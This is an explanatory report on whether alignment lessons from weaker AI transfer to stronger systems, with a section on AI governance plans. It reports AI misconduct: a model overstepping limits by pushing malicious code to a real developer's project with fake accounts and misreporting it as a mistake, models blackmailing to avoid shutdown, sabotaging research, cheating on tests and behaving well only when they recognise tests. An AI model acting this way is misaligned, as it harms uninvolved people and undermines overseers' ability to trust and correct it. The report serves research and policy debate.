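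The comment attributed to Kokotajlo treats "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Developers could make a try less of a first by testing the AI in very similar conditions and finding ways to stop it from recognising the tests. They could make it less critical by using independent monitors and other safeguards that can contain a failure, or by giving the AI something to gain from being honest. Both take time, and he thinks a company might pause for a month but not for a year, because its competitors would overtake it. In several war games run by the AI Futures Project, the simulated AIs warned their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next model, and the executives told them to go ahead.

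## Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones

Everything people have learned about alignment comes from AI that is too weak to take control. Transfer of lessons is the degree to which that knowledge still holds for stronger systems. The one-try argument depends on how well the lessons transfer, because a critical try is much less frightening if the same methods have just worked on a slightly weaker system. People argued about transfer for years with almost no measurements, but two studies from 2026 now provide some.

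### Failures that appear while they are still harmless

Paul Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* soon after it appeared in 2022. He agreed with much of it, but wrote that "we will be able to learn a lot about alignment from experiments" and expected fairly traditional research and development to work. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, supported this view in a comment, arguing that AI systems may start to deceive people "before they are able to competently deceive us", which would give developers some chances to try again.

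Marks's reason is that an AI might start misleading its developers at one level of ability and be able to get away with it only at a higher level. Children similarly try to lie years before they can do it convincingly, and their parents learn from the clumsy attempts. Developers could study the AI's behaviour in the period between the two levels. If the levels were ten points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that period would last about eight and a half months at the recent rate of 14 points a year, or a little over four months if progress doubled in speed.

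People can learn from an early failure only if they notice it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January 2026, during a hacking test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed this one. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, and by then Anthropic had released stronger models. A wider search of some 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Nobody learned anything from this failure for seven months, though Christiano and Marks could fairly say that people survived it and were able to study it.

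The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may try anything until they know it is safe. People would then try almost nothing new and would miss some trials that could have reduced existing dangers. In an earlier book with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, he argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who have no experience of it. The discovery of the flaw in HAWK, the proposed signature standard, is a good example of the safety gains he had in mind, because it came only after Anthropic had built a very capable model and a researcher used it to look for flaws.

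Wildavsky assumes that somebody survives the error and learns from it, so his argument doesn't support taking a critical try. It is a better objection to stopping experiments on weaker systems, but its strength there depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones. If they do, a ban on building slightly better models would deprive people of knowledge they will need later. If they don't, people would still lose benefits such as the HAWK discovery, but little that could help them align a superintelligence.

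### Handing the work over in small steps

One way to help lessons carry over is to keep each increase in capability small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes that people align only a system about as capable as themselves. That system then aligns a slightly more capable successor, which aligns the next one, so no generation has to align something vastly smarter than itself.

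In the more demanding version of the plan, the first system has to be so trustworthy that it would keep democratic institutions in power even if someone made it absolute ruler. The essay's author concedes that most people would fail this test. A seemingly kind college friend once told him that, given the option, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter that experiences maximum pleasure. The second version therefore starts from AI that people can trust only with research projects:

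1. Developers train agents on machine learning tasks that take an expert about 12 months, and check that the agents follow instructions.
2. They ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks.
3. They ask the 24-month system to build one that people can also trust in other fields, such as diplomacy, and continue from there.

This works only if building a trustworthy 24-month system is a 12-month task. It also requires agents to judge work harder than their own. The essay suggests that many 12-month agents could grade one 24-month agent together, or that the graders could withhold some answers, for instance by asking the trainee to forecast past events whose outcomes only the graders know.

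The essay also gives some evidence that obedience carries over to new tasks. Models that learn to follow instructions in one area, such as answering questions in English, also tend to follow them in programming and in other languages. To betray its developers, a research agent would have to disobey on a task much like those it trained on. The gap between those tasks is much smaller than the gap between research and commanding an army.

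Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of plan in their book. They think a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that people could not trust an AI smart enough to solve it. The essay replies that no single agent has to be a genius if thousands work together. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, running at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. However, research that has to happen in sequence would advance by only ten years, and the essay accepts that this could matter.

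Several readers thought the plan assumed what it was supposed to prove. One objection was that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can catch a model that rewrites its own tests, but they can't similarly check its advice about how to make its successor more obedient. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because that was easier than holding it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. In the same way, an AI could learn to write alignment plans that look convincing but don't work. The author answered that people need to check only the first system in the chain, since a slightly weaker AI would oversee each later one.

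Much therefore depends on whether a slightly flawed AI makes its successor less flawed or more so. Let m be the amount of misalignment in one generation, r the proportion of it that the successor inherits, and e the new misalignment that each handover adds:

next generation's m = r × m + e

Suppose the first generation of AI has no misalignment, and each later generation multiplies the misalignment it inherits by r and adds an amount e, here set to 1. If r is 0.5, each generation corrects half of what it inherits, and misalignment never rises above 2. If r is 1.2, misalignment reaches about 26 after ten generations. Nobody has measured r, but the essay predicts something like the first case, which it calls a "basin of instruction following", while its critics predict something like the second.

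### Why the lessons might not carry over

An AI that could take over has options that no weaker system has had, such as the essay's example of replacing people with puppets that say "you are so helpful". Developers could not have trained the AI to reject that option, because it did not exist during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such surprises to contraception, which defeats the purpose for which evolution gave people their desires. The essay responds that most people still want children, so evolution's goal carried over quite well. Both are partly right. Most people do want children, but in much of the world they have too few to keep the population stable, which shows that a goal can carry over to a considerable degree and still not be enough.

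A model may also behave well only while people are testing it. When a test exposes bad behaviour, developers usually retrain the model until it passes. Retraining may remove the behaviour or teach the model to recognise the test, and the scores look the same either way. AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 would sabotage research. It found no sabotage, but warned that sophisticated models might attempt it only when confident of success. If so, Marks's argument about order fails, since there would be no clumsy attempts to learn from.

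Greater ability can also make an old safeguard useless. Developers catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write as they work, but this helps only while the models need to write it down. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. New kinds of failure also keep turning up. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported that models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. A year later, their *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* described four more failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. This could mean that newer models fail in new ways, or only that researchers have looked in more places.

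In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argues that if people can see problems and fix them, they will probably survive without extra research. That research therefore matters most in worlds where this approach fails, such as those where failures stay hidden. It also follows that a run of apparently successful fixes is weaker evidence than it seems that people's methods work, because they would see the same run if the methods only hid the problems.

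One weakness in Wentworth's advice is that people can partly control whether trial and error works. They can build AI in smaller steps, watch each model for longer before starting the next, and test strong systems where they could contain a failure. This would make trial and error work in more cases, which could be as valuable as preparing for the cases where it fails.

As some readers of *Irretrievability* pointed out, Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about how much will transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones. Even the difference between two "high" rates of transfer can matter a lot. Suppose aligning the first dangerous system takes ten separate fixes, all developed on weaker models. If each has an independent 90% chance of still working, all ten will work about 35% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

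### A real failure, replayed

In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking abilities of seven models by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had internet access and ran without the usual safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 forbidden actions on the real internet in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's forbidden actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

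In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a project run by a software developer uninvolved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The project never accepted the code. AISI says that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

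Mythos 5 had called its target a "persona", as if AISI had made the developer up. In October 2026 AISI (2026) published an investigation into whether this was an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full account, describes how the researchers replayed the incident. They used compaction to summarise the model's work up to the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test. Using the altered summary, they let the model continue the task, with another AI making up the responses so that nothing reached the internet, and separately asked the model whether the attack would do harm.

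With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside its task more often than not. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Even when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its arguments that the developer was simulated were poor, and they all supported carrying on. In 90% of its answers it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such files. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although it was released in June of that year. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks, but their evidence is indirect.

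The replay shows poor transfer within a single model. Mythos 5 had learned to recognise the harm when asked about it, but it still attacked during a long and difficult task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison had the same mismatch to some degree. For three of them, it almost disappeared when the researchers asked whether the developer was real instead of whether the attack would harm a real person.

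To find out how common the behaviour was, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
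| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A weak model's good behaviour is evidence about a stronger one only if the weak model could have behaved badly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 attacked in none of their runs, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. Its successors, Sol and Astra, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. METR had a similar concern when it attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities.

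Astra's result also raises doubts about OpenAI's fix after the Hugging Face breach. Astra always stayed within its authorised target in the test OpenAI built from that breach, but it overstepped more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's challenges. The tests differ, and in 89% of AISI's runs Astra's reasoning included a statement that its results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. But its attacks still broke the rules of the task, and its good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not carry over to a fairly similar one.

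Anthropic's newer models did much better, and people disagree about why. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs in Anthropic's own replay, compared with 0–13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the simulated challenges, while later Anthropic models did so much more often.

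Suppose, as a rough calculation, that Opus 5 is as willing to attack as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. It would then have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs to bring its rate down from 60% to 1%. For Mythos 5.1 the figure is more than 99%. So either something besides test awareness improved, or the newer models almost always recognise tests. The second possibility is hard to exclude, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

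The incident gives some support to Christiano and Marks. The failure appeared in a model too weak to cause a disaster, it was clumsy enough for people to notice, and researchers could replay it thousands of times. But even with full access to the models' written reasoning, researchers could not establish whether the later improvement was real. This seriously limits what people can learn from early failures, though the study covers only hacking challenges.

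### AI agents as alignment researchers

The small-steps plan requires AI that can do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI can do it, using ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, invented training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

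The score on each benchmark was the proportion of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model behaves well in 40% of cases and a method raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that solved two of them and did nothing for a third scored zero. A separate monitor checked the agents' code for cheating, and the agents never saw the benchmark used for the final test.

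According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, the agents averaged 85% over several runs, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers averaged 20%. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

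The most useful results on transfer come from tests and models that the agents had not worked with. The methods improved behaviour on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to develop them against more than one benchmark, because methods developed against a single benchmark did not carry over. This is evidence for Christiano's view, but only across a small gap between weaker and stronger systems. The larger models were ordinary language models with the same known failures, and none was capable enough to plan around the tests.

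The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests this with simple checkable instructions, the scores of all ten repaired models fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's check for lost ability missed these drops because it could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a company would normally do.

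One part of the study comes closer to the small-steps plan. Chen and colleagues gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full process, had closed 72%. This is an example of weaker AI helping to align stronger AI, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch index (156 and 158), or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The best models of November were already 16 points beyond Opus 4.8, or eight more steps of that size.

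An earlier project tested a different kind of handover. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is the position people will be in if AI surpasses them. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher)

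If a weak teacher is right 60% of the time, a strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, and the same strong model trained by the weak teacher is right 75% of the time, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on a set of chat data after 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000. The agents could improve so quickly because the researchers already had the correct answers to score them against, which nobody will have when judging whether a superintelligence is aligned.

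A handover also requires AI researchers that don't cheat or sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents that reran the same method to get a lucky score. None of these became a reported result. AISI separately tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way in safety research. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. At rates of a few percent, a company running thousands of AI researchers would have many saboteurs. The models also did poorly on TASTE, where they had to judge which safety proposal was better without a benchmark to go by. For now, the evidence for a handover covers only failures that people already know how to measure.

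### How to measure transfer directly

A direct test would develop a fix on a weak model, freeze it, and see how well it works on a series of stronger ones. An AI company could do this with models it already has:

1. Choose four generations of models, each about 15 points above the last on the Epoch index.
2. Have one team train a hidden fault into some copies of each, such as sabotaging code only when nobody seems to be watching. Leave the other copies alone, so that false alarms show up.
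3. Let a second team, which does not know the fault, study only the weakest generation until it has a fix that works.
4. Apply the same fix, unchanged, to each stronger generation.
5. Let a third team develop a new fix for each stronger generation, as a measure of the best that anyone can do.
6. Measure misbehaviour in situations that look like ordinary use, and include the condition that sets off the fault.

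The transfer score would be the improvement from the old fix divided by the improvement from the new one. A score of 1 means the lesson carried over completely, and 0 means it didn't help. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model tested | Misbehaviour with no fix | With the old fix | With a new fix | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generation stronger | 40% | 15% | 10% | 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 |
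| Two generations stronger | 40% | 25% | 10% | 15 ÷ 30 = 0.50 |
| Three generations stronger | 40% | 37% | 10% | 3 ÷ 30 = 0.10 |

How fast the score falls would matter more than any single score. If the score stayed near 1 for a step of 15 points, developers could keep their steps that small and expect most of their methods to keep working after each one. A sudden drop would support Yudkowsky's view, especially if it happened when models began to recognise tests. Both sides should write down their predictions beforehand, since each could probably explain any result as consistent with its view afterwards.

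A second version would test the handover. A model with a known fault would do the alignment work on the next generation, which would then do the same for the one after. Researchers could then estimate r, the proportion of misalignment that each successor inherits, by comparing chains of models that start with different amounts of misalignment.

The experiment's main weakness is that researchers plant the faults through training, and such faults may be easier to remove than ones that arise naturally. Including natural failures, such as the attacks in AISI's challenges, would partly solve this. Even the strongest model in the series would be too weak to take over, so researchers would still have to extrapolate to the first model capable of doing so.

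## What to plan for when the date is unknown

Governments and AI companies have to plan before anyone knows when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. The AI Futures Project expects this in 2027. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

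In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that a plan is bad if it needs more time than there may be, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it that year.

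Four plans differ in what their supporters assume about the date, what happens if that assumption is wrong, how much they cost and whether people could undo them.

### Compulsory testing before release

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares advanced AI to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, would regulate AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes:

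1. A company trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. An outside body tests it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
3. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block the release, or reverse it if the model is already public.
4. The company must also protect its weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents in the four areas.

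Either a government agency or private firms under government inspection could do the testing. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

Until 2026 Anthropic supported only weaker laws, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents. Amodei says that nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and that disclosure would provide the evidence for better laws later. He called for binding rules after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well AI could find flaws in software. Moving from disclosure to binding rules as evidence builds up is a sensible way to handle an uncertain date, but it means lawmakers are always responding to the previous generation of models. Amodei worries that even the recent government actions are at least a year behind.

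The US government has already blocked models without such a law. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law because the US has no AI safety law. The episode shows that officials can act within days and reverse their decision, but a company cannot know in advance what standard its next model must meet.

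Testing before release also comes too late for one of the four risks. A company can use a model for months before release to help build its successor. Anthropic, for example, had unreleased models while METR was studying its speed-up. A regulator that can only block releases might not intervene until the model had done most of the dangerous research.

Voluntary promises have come first. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line that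 leaves room for the government to turn these steps into law "over time".

### A coordinated slowdown

By September, Amodei thought testing was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he did not propose to stop training new models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the models that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

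The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, which might require the US government to waive antitrust law. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that this agreement could include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

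Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so he believes "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on lessons from today's models applying to the first dangerous ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists four uses for that time: more careful operations, alignment, better tests, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a neural network.

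The time gained depends heavily on how soon the slowdown starts. Suppose that a dangerous level of ability is D months away at full speed, that companies take s months to agree, and that progress then continues at a fraction f of its former speed:

months gained = (D − s) × (1 ÷ f − 1)

If D is 12 months and progress drops to half speed immediately, people gain a year. If it takes nine months to agree on the slowdown, they gain only three months, and they would have to cut progress to a fifth of its speed to gain a full year. If D is 120 months, a nine-month delay makes little difference. When D is short, a slowdown is therefore most useful if companies can start it without waiting for a treaty.

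Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all backed the call, and The Straits Times reports that Nadella also indicated agreement. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) mentions a petition in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help pace automated AI development. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Jensen Huang considered the risks overblown. The Chinese government also opposed it, and NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* quotes its foreign ministry criticizing "fearmongering".

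In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a law that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a slower pace and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Much of this would address danger before release, which his June plan mostly missed. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

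### An international agreement to postpone superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes much further. They want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and presented the plan at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

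They agree that bans are usually a bad way to handle dangerous technologies, but think superintelligence is an exception because a failure could be irreversible. They also think a ban by one country would not be enough. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that the next country would probably need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

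Enforcement would rely on computing power, because leading AI models need thousands of expensive chips that few factories can make:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition and bring in other countries with offers of security and access to AI, or with sanctions if necessary.
2. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory.
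3. Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. The coalition prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and has to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission.
5. Member countries ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would help people evade the checks.

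The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. An H100 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, but does about half that in practice. A hidden group with 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A company with 100,000 such chips, roughly the number of processors OpenAI used for Astra, could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

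The training limit would weaken over time as algorithms improve. At the rate implied by the figures for GPT-2, about 2.5-fold a year, a legal run in 2037 could achieve as much as one about 10,000 times larger today. This is a rough calculation from one small model, but it shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. Those restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

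Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI abilities and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also see some risk of helping authoritarian governments, though less than on the present course. The coalition could reverse the agreement by raising the limits gradually. A sudden collapse would be much more dangerous, because companies could immediately use every idle chip in a race.

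### Resilience without a special plan for superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind such an agreement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to build products and reorganise work before a new AI ability has much effect. They think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent, so they do not plan for it.

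They want governments to learn more about the risks and to build resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). This means looking for weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. In slides for a World Bank paper, Narayanan also advises policymakers to encourage wider use of AI.

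*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues against restricting models mainly on the grounds that the restrictions would not last. It points out that bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are well known. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to control more and more of what people publish and build. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat these controls.

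Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of hacking, where programs called fuzzers, which feed software unexpected input until it breaks, have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download fuzzers, and software has become safer because defenders use them too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that AI may cause another such period.

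Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. When they wrote in May 2026, US unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average, although AI had improved enormously. According to their *At a glance*, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research in case studies they published in August. Responding to Anthropic's chart of the work its AI leads, Narayanan says he expects no sudden jump even if AI does every task that people can specify, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need engineers.

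This reply does not solve the problem with their plan. If they are wrong about superintelligence, better software would still help protect a hospital from criminals, but it would offer little protection against AI that controls the companies making the software. They answer that drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. That warning is fair, but a reader who thinks both outcomes are likely needs a plan for each.

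### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how much preparation time a broad law can need. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

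The first of these duties will therefore start more than six and a half years after the proposal. A law that took as long from today would start in the middle of 2033. That would be in time if AI replaces top researchers in 2037, but far too late if it does so in 2027. And the European law deals with fairly familiar uses of AI, for which regulators already had some precedents.

Narrow rules can take effect much faster. The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply, about four months after the amendment took effect. Companies did not have to wait for detailed standards to know what the ban prohibited. Anyone who thinks 2027 is a serious possibility should prefer short, simple rules that can start quickly, even if they cover less.

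### If it happens in 2027, and if it happens in 2037

| Plan | What supporters assume about the date | Main cost | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Very powerful AI may be a year or two away | Compliance work and later releases | Yes, by changing the law or lifting a block |
| Coordinated slowdown | Critical abilities are close, but there is time to agree | Later benefits and perhaps a smaller lead | Yes, quickly |
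| International postponement | Superintelligence may come soon, but not before a treaty | Useful AI abilities, secrecy and America's lead | Yes, but a sudden collapse could start a race |
| Resilience | Major effects take decades | Public money and competent administration | Mostly no need, since the defences remain useful |

Suppose that in late 2027 a company has an AI that can replace its best researchers. Only the voluntary first steps of Amodei's testing plan would probably be in place, since The Straits Times found no firm plans in Congress for a law. The safeguards would be outside audits under the accord, disclosure laws in a few states, and the export law for emergencies. The government could block the model's release, but might not know that the company was already using it to build a successor.

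The slowdown plan would leave in place evaluators inside at least one company and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to in September. The evaluators could probably tell people what was happening, which is very useful, but they could not stop it unless the company had promised in advance to obey some limit. If companies had started slowing down early in 2027, the AI might not exist yet.

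A treaty would almost certainly not be in force within a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and their plan would stop development before AI could automate AI research. Their draft would still be useful because a frightening event could change leaders' minds within days, and those leaders would then need a text to negotiate over and a method for finding AI chips. Resilience work would improve software security and perhaps the screening of DNA orders, but a year is too short for it to reach most small hospitals and local governments.

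Now suppose nothing of the kind happens until 2037. A testing agency would have ten years of experience and could compare its predictions with what models did after release. Its tests might also have become a routine that companies know how to pass. The slowdown would probably have ended years earlier, since rivals are unlikely to hold back for a decade if the feared event doesn't happen. Its lasting benefit would be whatever researchers had learned in the extra time, but it would also have delayed useful products. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so an unnecessary year of delay would do serious harm.

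If governments had adopted the international agreement and it had worked, nobody would have built such an AI by 2037 without the coalition's permission. People would have had ten years to solve alignment, but without experiments on more powerful models. They would have learned less than under a slowdown if the most important lessons come from strong models, but they would have been safer if those models are too risky to build. Resilience would do best in this case, because ten years is long enough to replace old software, train staff and find out which defences work.

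None of the four plans passes both of Mowshowitz's tests on its own. Resilience and a full testing agency may take more time than is available. A voluntary slowdown responds to a danger that people believe is close, and it needs a fallback if the danger is not. The treaty could work whether the date is early or late once governments had signed it, but getting it signed may take longer than the time left.

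### Wrong targets, incumbents and rivals

Critics of early regulation say that lawmakers will aim at the wrong danger, which is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that under a fixed list of safety requirements, a company is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. He says this has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, which are much easier to change than a law.

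A rule that targets the right danger can still miss important cases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that the Act's duty to report incidents has important limits, and that attacks like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty with the law's purpose in mind.

The best reply is to write the duty into law and let officials change the details. A law can require a competent outside test for loss of control without naming the test, and can let the regulator change the computing threshold each year. This gives officials more discretion, which makes Amodei's protection against favouritism more important. This approach does not help if the law's list of dangers leaves out a whole category.

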